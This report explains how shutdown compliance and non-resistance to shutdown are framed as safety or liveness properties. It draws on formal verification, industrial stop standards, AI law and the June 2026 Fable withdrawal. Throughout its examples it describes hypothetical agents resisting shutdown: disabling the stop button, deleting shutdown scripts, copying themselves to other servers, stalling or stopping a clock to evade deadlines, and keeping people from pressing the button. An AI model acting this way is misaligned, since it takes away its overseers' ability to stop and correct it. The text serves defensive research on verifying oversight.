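# Shutdown compliance and corrigibility as safety or liveness properties

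## How safety and liveness properties are defined

An AI system is corrigible if it tolerates or helps with correction and shutdown by its overseers, the people or bodies entitled to tell it to stop. Shutdown compliance, the simplest part of corrigibility, means that the system halts when an overseer gives a stop command. To prove that their systems comply, developers need formal verification, the branch of computer science that uses mathematics to establish whether a system meets a written requirement.

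Formal verification sorts requirements into two main classes. A safety property forbids something, and any violation can be seen in a finite stretch of the system's behavior. A liveness property requires that something eventually happen, and no finite stretch of behavior can refute it, because the required event could still happen later. "The agent never disables its stop button" is a safety property. "The agent halts at some time after a stop command" is a liveness property, though adding a deadline makes it a safety property. A requirement's class determines what evidence could count against it and what kind of proof could establish it. Some of the requirements grouped under corrigibility fit neither class, for reasons that depend on the exact definitions.

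### Runs, prefixes and trace properties

A run is an infinite sequence of states, σ = s₀ s₁ s₂ …, that a system passes through. By convention, a system that halts repeats its last state forever, so its runs are infinite too. A prefix is a finite initial part of a run, and an observer only ever sees a prefix. A trace property is a set of allowed runs. A system has the property if every run it can produce is in the set.

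This is the framework of *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985), which set the modern definitions. No real system runs forever, but Lamport defends the infinite run as a convenient abstraction, like the infinite set of integers, in *Session 9 Liveness*, part of a tutorial on the specification language TLA+.

A toy agent will supply the examples from here on. At each step it is in one of four states:

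- *working*: it pursues its task, and no stop command is outstanding;
- *commanded*: a stop command has arrived, and the agent has so far neither halted nor acted against it;
- *interfering*: it acts against the stop mechanism, for instance by cutting the wire to the button;
- *halted*.

A *working* step may also be labeled *done* if the agent completes its task in that step. The agent's program determines which states can follow each state. One program produces the run *working, working, commanded, halted, halted, …* A worse one produces *working, commanded, interfering, working, working, …*, where the agent receives a command, disables the button and returns to its task.

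### The two tests

The distinction goes back to Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), a paper on programs in which several processes run at once. A safety property states that "something will not happen", and a liveness property states that "something must happen". Robert Floyd had earlier shown how to prove that an ordinary program never stops with a wrong answer and that it does stop. Few multiprocess programs are meant to stop, so Lamport needed broader versions of both properties, as he recalled in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024). He took the names from Petri nets, an older diagram notation for concurrent systems, where they mean something else. Lamport gave a rigorous definition of safety in 1984, and Alpern and Schneider gave one of liveness in 1985.

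In the formal tests below, P is a trace property, α is any prefix, β is any infinite sequence of states, σᵢ is the first i states of the run σ, and αβ is α followed by β.

**Safety:** for every run σ, if σ ∉ P, then ∃i ≥ 0 such that ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P.

In words: every run that violates P does so at some finite point, after which no continuation repairs it.

**Liveness:** ∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ P.

In words: every prefix, however unpromising, has at least one continuation that satisfies P.

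The requirement "a halted agent stays halted" is a safety property. A run that violates it, such as *working, halted, working, …*, has some other state immediately after *halted*. The prefix ending in that state already contains the forbidden restart, so no continuation can satisfy the requirement. This also means the requirement is not a liveness property.

The requirement "the task is finished at some time" is a liveness property because any prefix without *done* can be extended with a step labelled *done*, followed by any other steps. It is not a safety property because the run *working, working, working, …* violates it, yet every finite prefix of that run can still be extended to include *done*.

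The prefix *working, halted* also counts as repairable, even though a properly built agent does no work after it halts, because the tests range over all sequences of states, including those that no sensible program would produce. Lamport's tutorial explains that someone who knows the program may be able to infer that it will never terminate, but someone who sees only the execution cannot, and a property's class depends on what the second person can infer.

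The two requirements differ in whether a log of the agent's behavior can prove or refute them. A single log containing a restart refutes "a halted agent stays halted", but no log, however long, can prove it. A log containing *done* proves "the task is finished at some time" for that run, but no log can refute it.

Alpern and Schneider argued that the liveness test could not be looser than it is. If some prefix had no continuation in P, that prefix would be a "bad thing" that P forbids, and P would be at least partly a safety property. They also rejected a stricter test, "absolute liveness", which requires that an allowed run stay allowed whatever finite sequence one puts in front of it. This test excludes requirements of the form "every request eventually gets an answer". A run with no requests and no answers satisfies such a requirement, but putting a single request in front of it makes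 it a violation. Orders to stop are requests of this kind, so the looser test is the useful one for shutdown. Alpern and Schneider thought it naive to hope for a proof that their definition was correct, because "good thing" and "bad thing" are not well-defined concepts.

### Always, eventually, next

Longer requirements become hard to read when every "for all" and "there exists" is written out. Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed for computer science in 1977, abbreviates them with a few operators. Each formula is true or false at a given position in a run, and a run satisfies the formula if it is true at the first position. Jackson (2023), in *Linear Temporal Logic*, a set of lecture slides, gives these meanings:

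| Formula | Reading | True at a position if |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next p | p holds at the next position |
| F p | eventually p | p holds at this position or some later one |
| G p | always p | p holds at this position and every later one |
| p U q | p until q | q holds at this position or some later one, and p holds at every position from here up to just before it |

The future includes the present here. This is the usual convention in computer science, while philosophers tend to start the future strictly after now, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* explains. Some authors, including Lamport, write □ for G and ◇ for F.

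The toy agent's two requirements become G(*halted* ⇒ X *halted*) and F *done*. Operators also nest, and their order matters. G F *working* means that the agent works infinitely often, perhaps with long interruptions. F G *halted* means that from some point on it stays halted. Whether a formula expresses a safety or a liveness property depends on the tests, not on whether it begins with G or F. For example, G F *working* begins with "always" but is a liveness property, since any prefix can be followed by endless work.

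### Splitting a requirement in two

Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. Alpern and Schneider's example is "until". For the toy agent, *working* U *halted* means that the agent does nothing but work until it halts, and that it does halt. No continuation of the prefix *working, interfering* can satisfy this, so it is not a liveness property. The run *working, working, working, …* violates it, but every finite prefix of that run can still be continued in a way that satisfies it, so it is not a safety property. It is the conjunction of a safety property, that no state other than *working* comes before the first *halted*, and a liveness property, F *halted*. Temporal logic has an operator for the safety part, W ("weak until"), where p W q also allows p to hold forever. Jackson lists the equivalence p U q ≡ (p W q) ∧ F q.

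Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck classified "p until q" as a liveness property in a 1985 paper. Alpern and Schneider disagreed in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (1986), arguing that p failing before q holds is plainly a "bad thing".

Like "until", every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider's 1985 proof uses topology, but there is also a short proof using prefixes.

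1. Given a trace property P, let C be the set of runs all of whose prefixes have some continuation in P. C contains P. C is also a safety property, because a run outside C has a prefix with no continuation in P, and every other run that begins with that prefix is then outside C too.
2. Let L be the set of all runs except those that are in C but not in P. A run in both C and L must be in P, and every run in P is in both. So P = C ∩ L.
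3. L is a liveness property. Take any prefix α. If α has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L. If it has none, then every continuation of α lies outside C, and so again in L. ∎

The construction can reveal a prohibition that nobody wrote down. Suppose a designer asks for both toy requirements, G(*halted* ⇒ X *halted*) and F *done*. Neither forbids early shutdown on its own, but together they in effect do. The prefix *working, halted* has no good continuation, because the agent must stay halted and can no longer finish. By step 1, C therefore contains the runs in which a halted agent stays halted *and the agent never halts before the task is done*. L contains the runs in which the agent at some time either finishes or halts.

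The only trace property that is both a safety property and a liveness property is the one that allows every run. If a safety property excludes even one run, that run has a prefix that cannot be extended to an allowed run, so the property is not a liveness property. A requirement that excludes at least one run is a safety property, a liveness property or a mixture of the two.

Two safety properties combined always make a safety property, but two liveness properties combined may not make a liveness property. For example, F G *halted* and F G *working* are each liveness properties, since any prefix can lead into either ending, but no run satisfies both. Gordon Plotkin, whose topological account of the two classes Alpern and Schneider built on, was unhappy with their definition for this reason. Alpern and Schneider kept the definition and proved, alongside their main theorem, that if a system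 has at least two possible states, every trace property is the intersection of two liveness properties. So a list of requirements can be violated in finite time even if each requirement is a liveness property on its own.

### What the class means for a proof

A verifier proves a safety property with an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. In temporal logic this is the induction principle p ∧ G(p ⇒ X p) ⇒ G p. Lamport's 1977 paper gives an example in which one process puts messages into a buffer with room for b of them and another takes messages out. The paper checks each step of each process in turn to show that the number n of messages in the buffer always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b. This method avoids enumerating the orders in which the two processes might act.

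"A halted agent stays halted" concerns two moments, but adding a variable turns it into a statement about a single state. Let *stopped* be false at the start and become permanently true as soon as the agent halts. The invariant is then "if *stopped* is true, the agent is *halted*", and the verifier only has to check that no step of the program leads out of *halted*. Lamport asserted in a 1977 paper that every safety property can be written as an invariant if one adds suitable variables.

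A liveness proof also needs a quantity that must run out. For the toy agent, this can be a counter of the remaining task steps. If every step lowers the counter, and the step that brings it to zero is labeled *done*, the agent must finish, because a whole number cannot decrease forever. Computer scientists call the counter a variant function and the argument a well-foundedness argument. The argument fails if the agent can stay in *commanded* or *interfering* without lowering the counter. The liveness requirement itself may then be false, because the agent might stay there forever.

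Alpern and Schneider's 1986 paper proved this rule of thumb for properties that a certain kind of automaton can express. The automaton reads a run state by state and rejects it if it meets a state for which it has no move, or if from some point on it visits only non-accepting states. The first kind of rejection is the "bad thing" of a safety property, and invariants are enough to exclude it. The second is the absence of a "good thing", and excluding it requires a variant function, which shows that the automaton must eventually leave the non-accepting states. A liveness proof is more demanding than a safety proof because it also needs invariants to keep track of where the system can be in the meantime.

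A liveness proof also needs an assumption that safety proofs do not. A program that stops taking steps violates no safety property, but it never finishes its task. Lamport's tutorial therefore adds a fairness condition to each algorithm, roughly that a process keeps taking steps if it can. Fairness is a liveness property, so no one can confirm it by watching the system for a finite time.

### Requirements on the whole set of runs

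Some requirements are not trace properties because they cannot be judged one run at a time. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call a requirement on a system's whole set of runs a hyperproperty. Formally, a hyperproperty H is a set of sets of runs. A system whose set of runs is T satisfies H if T ∈ H, whereas it has the trace property P if T ⊆ P. One of their examples is response time. Requiring the mean response time in each run to be under one second is a trace property, but requiring the mean over all runs to be under one second is not. Suppose a system has two runs, one with a single response after 0.2 seconds and one with a single response after 1.4 seconds. The mean over both runs is 0.8 seconds, so the system meets the second requirement. If the fast run is removed, the mean rises to 1.4 seconds and the system fails. Removing a run can never make a system violate a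 trace property it had, because each remaining run still satisfies that property. Noninterference, a security condition on whether secret inputs affect what outsiders observe, is also a hyperproperty.

The wider class matters because plans for provably safe AI are not limited to trace properties. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes research on AI systems that would meet their specification with certainty or with a guaranteed probability. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) define the specification as a mathematical description of which effects on a modeled world are acceptable, and they allow it to include probabilities, counterfactual questions and hyperproperties.

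The literature does not always use "safety" in Alpern and Schneider's strict sense. Dalrymple and colleagues state in a footnote that they instead use the word for the most important specifications of correct behavior. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of verification for agents built on large language models, defines a safety property as any temporal-logic formula about the agent's plan, which would make F *done* a safety property. The looser usage causes few problems there because the plans are finite sequences of actions, so anyone who reads a plan to its last action knows whether *done* occurred. The overseer of an agent with no fixed last step cannot check this way, so the strict sense is the one to use for such an agent.

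## Halting after a stop command, with and without a deadline

At a minimum, an overseer can require an agent to halt after someone presses its stop button. This requirement is a liveness property, but adding a time limit makes it a safety property. The limit has to be long enough for the agent to stop without causing damage and short enough that stopping still prevents some damage.

### Eventual halting

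For the toy agent, eventual halting is the formula

G(*commanded* ⇒ F *halted*)

Under this formula, whenever a stop command is outstanding, the agent must halt at some later time. This is a liveness property because any prefix can be extended to a run that satisfies the formula. If the agent halts at the next step and stays halted, and no further commands arrive, every *commanded* step in the prefix has a *halted* step after it. Even an agent that has spent a million steps in *commanded* or *interfering* has not yet violated eventual halting, because it might halt at the next step. If it never halts, it does violate the requirement, but no finite log can show this, so eventual halting is not a safety property.

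A log cannot prove eventual halting either, although it could prove F *done*. An agent that has obeyed fifty stop commands, with a restart after each, may still ignore the fifty-first. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, by Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, illustrates this with a "ghost monitor", an imaginary device that watches a run and tracks which verdicts are still possible. One of the paper's examples is the requirement that every request for a resource is eventually granted, which has the same form as eventual halting. The monitor can never rule out "satisfied", and it can never rule out "violated" either, since another request may always come and go ungranted.

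The formula is also satisfied by an agent that halts for one step and then goes back to work. Adding "a halted agent stays halted" rules this out, but the combined requirement is neither a safety nor a liveness property. It isn't a safety property because an agent that stalls forever violates it without doing so at any finite point, and it isn't a liveness property because nothing the agent does after a restart can undo the violation. By Alpern and Schneider's theorem, the requirement can be split into a safety part and a liveness part.

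### Halting within d steps

Let F≤d p mean that p holds at this position or at one of the next d. This adds nothing new to the logic, since F≤2 p, for example, is short for p ∨ X p ∨ X X p. Bounded halting is then

G(*commanded* ⇒ F≤d *halted*)

If d = 5 and a command arrives at step 3, the agent must be halted by step 8. Any prefix ending at or before step 7 can still be extended to meet the deadline, because the agent can halt at step 8. If steps 3 to 8 contain no *halted*, the agent has missed the deadline, and nothing it does later can change that. For any d and any arrival step i, a violation is likewise final by step i + d, so bounded halting is a safety property.

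| After a command at step 3, the agent | Eventual halting | Halting within 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| halts at step 7 and stays halted | satisfied | satisfied |
| halts at step 9 and stays halted | satisfied | violated, final at step 8 |
| never halts | violated, but no prefix shows it | violated, final at step 8 |

If an overseer adds a deadline, a log is enough to show that an agent violated the requirement, but the agent that halts at step 9 then counts as a violator because it halted too late.

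The deadline also changes the proof. Suppose the agent's shutdown routine takes at most five steps. Let *left* be the number of steps the routine still has to run, and *wait* the number of steps since the command. Each step of the routine lowers *left* by one and raises *wait* by one, so their sum never exceeds five. The agent halts when *left* reaches zero, so *wait* is then at most five. The bound on the sum is an invariant, and it includes *left*, the countdown that a liveness proof would need.

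Steps are a poor unit for a deadline if the agent controls how long they last. A program that freezes after step 5 never violates a requirement to halt by step 8, because it never reaches step 8. Overseers therefore need to measure the deadline on a clock that keeps running even if the agent freezes.

### Deadlines in clock time

When each state carries a time instead of being counted in whole steps, bounded halting is no longer a safety property by the strict test. Suppose a command arrives at time 0 and the deadline is d = 1. An observer records the agent's state at times 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on, halving the remaining time at each observation, and finds it in *commanded* every time. This run contains infinitely many observations, all before time 1. The agent never halts, so the run violates bounded halting. Yet every finite prefix ends while the agent could still halt in time, so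 no prefix is a final violation, which the strict test requires.

Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, responded to a complaint that researchers had made repeatedly: the two classes did not fit requirements about real time. He traced the misfit to an unstated assumption that time keeps moving, and he defined safety and liveness relative to a condition, such as the progress of time. Let D be the set of runs in which time advances without limit. A property P is then a safety property relative to D if

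for every run σ ∈ D, if σ ∉ P, then ∃i ≥ 0 such that ∀β with σᵢβ ∈ D: σᵢβ ∉ P.

D excludes the halving run. Every run in D contains an observation later than time 1. If the agent has not halted by time 1, the prefix ending at that observation violates the deadline, and no continuation can undo the violation. Bounded halting is therefore a safety property again relative to D. Eventual halting remains a liveness property because, after any prefix, the agent can still halt later as time continues to advance.

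The condition that defines D is itself a liveness property, since any prefix can continue with time advancing forever. With a deadline, the overseer must still assume that something will keep happening, but the assumption is now about the clock instead of the agent, which is usually much easier to accept. A clock that ticks once a millisecond cannot fit infinitely many ticks into one second, but it can stop. Henzinger and colleagues measure response times by counting clock ticks that appear in the log among other events. If the ticks stop, the count never passes d, so an agent that could stop the clock could stall without ever missing its deadline. The clock therefore has to be out of the agent's reach.

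### A stated bound and an unstated one

A manufacturer might promise that its agent always halts within some fixed time without stating that time. The formula then has a variable d instead of a number and needs the quantifier "there exists a d". The property's class depends on where that quantifier appears.

In one version, each run has its own bound on the delay between a stop command and halting. This is a trace property, and a liveness property, because any prefix contains finitely many commands, and if the agent halts now and no more arrive, one of the delays is the longest. In the other version, a single bound covers every run the system can produce. This is a hyperproperty. Suppose the first system in a series always halts one step after its only command, the second two steps after, and so on. Each system has a bound, but a system that can behave like any of them has none, because for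 any proposed bound d it has a run that takes d + 1 steps to halt. If this were a trace property, the combined system would have it too, since all of its runs would be allowed. Deleting runs showed that average response time is a hyperproperty, but it would not show that here, because removing runs cannot make the longest delay longer.

If a program has a finite number N of states and is guaranteed to halt eventually after a stop command, without any fairness assumption, then it always halts within N steps of the command. If it could run for more than N steps, it would visit some state twice, and it could then repeat the same loop forever. But N is enormous for any real program, because even 300 bits of memory allow 2³⁰⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

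No finite collection of logs can refute a promise to halt within an unstated time limit, because the limit might always be longer than the longest delay so far. Stating the limit makes the promise refutable. As Henzinger and colleagues show, the claim that the longest response time is at most v fails as soon as some request has waited longer than v. They also show that no finite log can refute the claim that the long-run average response time is at most v, because later responses can always bring the average back down. An overseer who wants a requirement that tests can refute should therefore limit the response time for every command rather than the average.

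### What counts as halted

The formula treats *halted* as a single state. Engineers who design machines have had to distinguish several. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories:

| Category | How the machine stops |
|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts goes off at once |
| 1 | The controls bring the machine to rest under power, and then the power goes off |
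| 2 | The controls bring the machine to rest, and the power stays on |

According to Schneider Electric, an industrial controls maker, a risk assessment determines which of these stop categories a machine needs under ISO 13850, the emergency stop standard. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, explains that Category 2 is for changing operating modes and that manufacturers may not use it to stop a machine in a dangerous situation.

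Category 0 sets a deadline of zero for cutting the power, but the machine itself may coast. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, a page of product documentation, warns users not to enter the zone of operation while the machine runs down. Logs of the current and the motion would give different halting times, so a designer has to decide which of the two *halted* refers to before choosing the deadline d.

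Category 1 requires the power to stay on until the machine is at rest. If only standstill can trigger the power cut, a machine with a failed brake may keep its power forever, and no finite log would show that the cut will never come. A timer that starts at the command and cuts the power regardless would provide a deadline, but it would sometimes cut the power while the machine is still moving.

In a refinery or chemical plant, the order of shutdown steps matters more. A running plant keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and an abrupt halt can cause the release that operators are trying to prevent, as Oren Perez explains in his legal study *The Law of Stop* (2026). Plants therefore shut down in a fixed sequence. Sensors start it when a measurement crosses a threshold, and valves then bring the plant to a defined safe state. In a common design, a loss of power or signal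 also drives the plant toward that state. US rules on hazardous chemicals require emergency shutdown "in a safe and timely manner", where "safe" covers the order of the steps and "timely" calls for a deadline without specifying its length.

A first attempt at the full requirement is G(*commanded* ⇒ F≤d (*halted* ∧ *safe*)). It is still a safety property, but it covers only the moment of halting, and a railway accident shows why that is not enough. On the evening of July 5, 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. The hand brakes were too few to hold it without the air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. After a fire in the lead locomotive, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, following railway instructions. The air pressure leaked away, and just before 1 a.m., hours after it had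 halted, the train began to roll. The derailment and fire killed 47 people. Canadian and US regulators responded with new rules on securing trains after they stop.

The convention that a halted system repeats its last state forever is reasonable for a program but false of a train on a hill. It is also false of much that an AI agent leaves behind. Perez points out that tasks the agent has already scheduled, and instructions it has already sent, can take effect after the halt. A better requirement is that within d steps the system reaches a state that is both halted and safe, and that it stays that way until an authorized person releases it:

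G(*commanded* ⇒ F≤d ((*halted* ∧ *safe*) W *released*))

This is also a safety property. The system has only d + 1 moments at which it could begin to comply. In a violating run, the attempt starting at each of these moments fails at some finite point, and once all have failed, no continuation can satisfy the property.

### Choosing the deadline

Let m be the shortest time in which the system can reach a safe halt, and let h be the time from the command to the harm that the command should prevent. A useful deadline is at least m and less than h.

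A deadline shorter than m makes the requirement impossible to meet once a command arrives. Suppose a plant controller needs six steps to close its valves in order. Its designers require it to halt within five steps of a command and never to halt before the last valve is closed. If a command arrives while all the valves are open, the controller must break one rule or the other. Each rule looks reasonable, but together they require that no command arrive while all the valves are open, just as "finish the task" and "stay halted" together ruled out early shutdown. This hidden requirement is especially unwelcome because an agent could meet it by keeping anyone from pressing the button.

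Some systems avoid the conflict by having two kinds of stop. Perez describes how Washington's transit authority used a "glide stop" for ordinary halts, which brought an escalator gently to rest within 60 inches, and an emergency stop, which took effect at once and could throw riders off balance. Regulators can also set different deadlines for different cases. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, its order was "effective immediately", but aircraft already in the air could continue to their "soonest planned landing".

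A deadline longer than h is easy to meet but useless. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. If the sale takes two seconds and d is ten, the agent can sell everything and still halt on time. Measurements of agents that drift into violations in small steps suggest how short the deadline may have to be. Perez cites a monitor, built by Dhodapkar and Pishori, that detected 94.7% of violations, with an average warning of 3.7 steps. Even if an overseer gave the stop command at the moment of the warning, an agent allowed five steps to halt could often commit the violation first. Classifying halting as a safety property doesn't help in choosing the deadline, because it is a safety property whether the limit is one step or a million. But with a limit of a million steps, at a thousand steps a second, the overseer would have to wait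 almost 17 minutes for proof that the agent had failed to halt on time.

Sometimes m is larger than h, and then no deadline works. The remedy is to change the system or how it operates. Perez notes that no rule can shorten the time physics requires to brake a train, but regulators can limit speeds and set distances between trains so that trains can stop in time. For AI agents, he recommends permissions and gates that restrict what an agent can do before it needs to be stopped. For example, requiring an agent to get approval for each large trade lengthens h.

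Even when a long deadline suits the machine, waiting can be hard on people who don't know whether their command was received. In 2013, a motor fault filled a London Underground carriage with smoke at Holland Park station, and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen people, including children, climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody told the passengers that it had gone through. An observer who has seen only a prefix of an execution likewise cannot distinguish a delayed response from no response. A second, much shorter deadline for acknowledging the command would help. If the agent must acknowledge the command within one step and halt within five, the overseer can find out at step one that the agent has not received it.

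### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The best-known legal requirement of this kind is Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act (2024). Providers of high-risk systems must build them so that human overseers can "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state".

The clause sets no deadline. Read as a requirement on runs, it becomes G(*pressed* ⇒ F (*halted* ∧ *safe*)), which requires the system to eventually halt in a safe state after someone presses the button. On this reading, a system still running a week later has not yet violated the clause, since it may halt tomorrow. A court would hardly accept that argument, and would probably take "stop" to mean stopping within a reasonable time. But the court would set that deadline only after the event, so an engineer testing the system beforehand would have to guess it.

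The clause can also be read as a requirement on what the overseer *can* do, under which a halt must be available at every moment, whether or not anyone asks for one. This requirement is not a trace property, because a system that satisfies a trace property still satisfies it after some of its runs are removed. If an agent can either work forever or halt, removing the runs in which it halts takes away its ability to stop.

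Providers could state a deadline d themselves, either in the technical documentation, where the Act already obliges them to assess the oversight measures, or in the instructions for use, where they must describe those measures. Under Article 79, when a national authority finds that a high-risk system breaks the rules, it must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within a period that the authority chooses, and in any case within fifteen working days. A recall can include disabling a system already in use. But the Act sets no limit on how long a system can take to halt after someone presses its stop button. Perez observes that the Act also doesn't give any public authority the power to press that button.

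### Stop provisions in forty instruments

Perez compared forty laws, standards and company policies on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea, Vietnam and international bodies. He looked for three kinds of binding provision: a power for public authorities to order a halt, a duty on private parties to carry one out, and a duty to build in the capacity to halt. Seven of the forty contain at least one. They are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

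Thirteen of the forty are state laws on companion chatbots, which Perez groups in a single row of his chart. Counting them as one law would change the proportion from seven in forty to seven in twenty-eight. He also left out laws on particular activities, such as vehicle codes, which may contain stop powers. On his closer reading of the seven, only the EU AI Act, the Vietnamese law and the older of the two Korean acts make it possible to halt a running system. The other four apply to a service or to someone's right to use it.

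Both Asian laws in that group specify what triggers a halt. In Korea, the head of any central government agency may require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. In Vietnam, developers and providers must respond to a serious incident by fixing, suspending or recalling the system, and the authorities may also demand a suspension. Perez reports no time limit for the halt in either law. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to stop generating illegal content "promptly" but give no specific deadline. The company frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind include commitments to delay or withhold models, but none of them provides for halting a model that is already running.

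A deadline matters only if someone gives the stop command. A run with no command satisfies bounded halting for every d, however much damage the system does. Perez had two language models from rival laboratories classify about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody and nothing stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, the missing element was usually legal authority if the harm was informational or economic, and technical capacity if the system acted physically or on its own. The database is not a random sample of AI systems, so the 80% is not an estimate of how often stops fail in general.

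### The order of June 12, 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic was reportedly given a deadline of minutes to withdraw two models. On June 9, it had released Fable 5, a general-use version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards. Three days later, after Amazon had reported a way around the safeguards, Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers under pressure from the US government.

News reports widely gave the deadline as 90 minutes. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) attributes the figure to an unnamed Anthropic source, who said that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* repeats the figure and cites a company spokesperson who had told Politico of a strict order with a deadline. An official told Axios that the administration had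 tried to get Anthropic to pull the model during hours of unsuccessful talks that morning. The two accounts can both be true, since an ultimatum may follow failed talks, but the 90-minute figure comes from the company's side. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) does not repeat it and gives only the time the written directive arrived, 5:21 p.m.

That directive was a letter from the Commerce Department requiring Anthropic to apply for a license before any export or transfer of the models "until further notice," as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also describes a licensing requirement, covering access by any foreign person, including those Anthropic employed. The letter did not tell Anthropic to switch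 anything off, but the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it complied by cutting off everyone.

Users lost access to Fable at about 10 p.m., according to Axios. If the telephone call was a stop command with d = 90 minutes, the violation became final at 2:30 p.m., and the withdrawal seven and a half hours later could not undo it. The letter gave Anthropic no time to comply. It prohibited "foreign access without a license", so any such access after 5:21 p.m. would have violated it immediately. Whether the uses between then and 10 p.m. violated it is a legal question, because the rules restrict exports. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as unsettled whether a person who sends a prompt to a model and reads the reply has received an export.

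Neither instruction quite fits the definition of a stop command with a deadline. A stop command has to be authorized, and nobody has made public a legal basis for the 90-minute demand. The letter invoked legal authority, which a lawsuit filed on June 23 disputes, but it ordered a restriction on access, not a halt.

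## Formal definitions of not resisting shutdown

An agent that keeps everyone away from its stop button never misses a deadline for halting after a stop command, because no command ever arrives. Definitions of the shutdown problem therefore usually cover the agent's behavior both before and after the command. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the problem as designing agents that shut down when asked, do not try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursue their goals competently.

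Halting on request is a liveness property unless it must happen by a deadline, which makes it a safety property. "Not resisting" has no settled classification because researchers define it differently. A definition can ban particular acts, require only that the agent end up shut down, or concern what a learning agent does in the long run if people keep interrupting it.

### A ban on listed acts

The simplest definition lists the acts that count as resistance and forbids them. For the toy agent, this is

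G ¬*interfering*

A run that violates the ban enters *interfering*, and no continuation can undo that, so the ban is a safety property. It is also an invariant as it stands, since it concerns one state at a time. A verifier only has to check that no step of the program leads into *interfering*.

Overseers can also enforce a ban of this kind while the agent runs. *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness* (Manolios and Trefler, 2003) cites Fred Schneider's argument that the enforceable security properties are safety properties. A monitor can check each proposed act against the list and block the first forbidden one. It could not enforce "the task is finished at some time" in this way, because there is no last moment at which to step in.

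The toy agent has a single state called *interfering*, but the designer of a real agent has the harder task of listing the acts that belong there, such as cutting the wire, deleting the shutdown script, or copying itself to another server. An agent that interferes by a method not on the list still satisfies the formula. The list can also be too broad. An agent told to clear a full disk might delete the shutdown script along with everything else, which would violate the formula even though the agent wasn't trying to avoid shutdown. Adding "in order to avoid shutdown" would excuse the accident, but the requirement would then be about incentives, which a log of states does not contain.

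The overseer also has to be able to see the act. Deleting the script violates the ban at a definite step, but nobody can tell from a log that records network traffic and not file changes.

### Ending up shut down

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, look at where the agent ends up instead of what it does on the way. They model the agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent picks an action and receives a reward, and the current state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state. A policy π specifies how the agent picks an action in each state. The value of π in a state is the expected sum of the rewards from there on, with each reward multiplied by a factor γ below 1 for every step of delay.

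S_safe is a set of shutdown states that the agent cannot leave once it enters. A policy is "bounded time safe" if, from any starting state, it reaches S_safe with probability 1 after a finite number of steps. A quantitative version covers all the policies that a highly capable agent might follow. A policy is ε-optimal if its value in every state is less than ε below the best possible value. The decision process is (N, ε)-safe if every ε-optimal policy takes at most N steps on average to reach S_safe.

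The trace property behind this definition is F *halted*, a liveness property that requires a halt even if nobody gives a stop command. Since the agent cannot leave a shutdown state, every run that satisfies F *halted* also satisfies eventual halting. But neither property rules out resistance before the halt. The run *working, commanded, interfering, working, halted, halted, …* satisfies both, although the agent disabled the button and went back to work. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows an agent to resist, and even to influence the decision to shut it down, provided that it shuts down later. They point to a stricter definition by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, "shutdown instructability", which requires among other things that the agent always shut down on request.

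The condition "with probability 1" also means that the definition is not a trace property. Suppose an agent flips a fair coin at each step and halts on heads. It could flip tails forever, so it does not have the trace property F *halted*. But an endless run of tails has probability zero, so the agent is bounded time safe.

N limits the average time to shutdown over many runs, so despite the name it is not a deadline like the one in bounded halting. A single run can take much longer than N steps, although at most one run in ten can take 10N steps or more. In an example from Gunter and colleagues, any agent, however dangerous, meets the limit if every step has a 1/N chance of dropping it into S_safe. With N at one million, such an agent could fight its overseers at every step until chance shut it down, and it would have about a 37% probability of still running after a million steps.

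A careful choice of S_safe removes some of these problems. For instance, the designer may count a state as safe only if the agent shut down within five minutes of deployment, or only if it shut down without copying itself elsewhere. The state must then record past events, as the variable *stopped* did to turn "a halted agent stays halted" into an invariant. If S_safe contains only halted states that no interference preceded, the requirement becomes (¬*interfering*) U *halted*. Like the earlier "until" formula, this is part safety and part liveness.

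### Whether the behavior survives a change of setting

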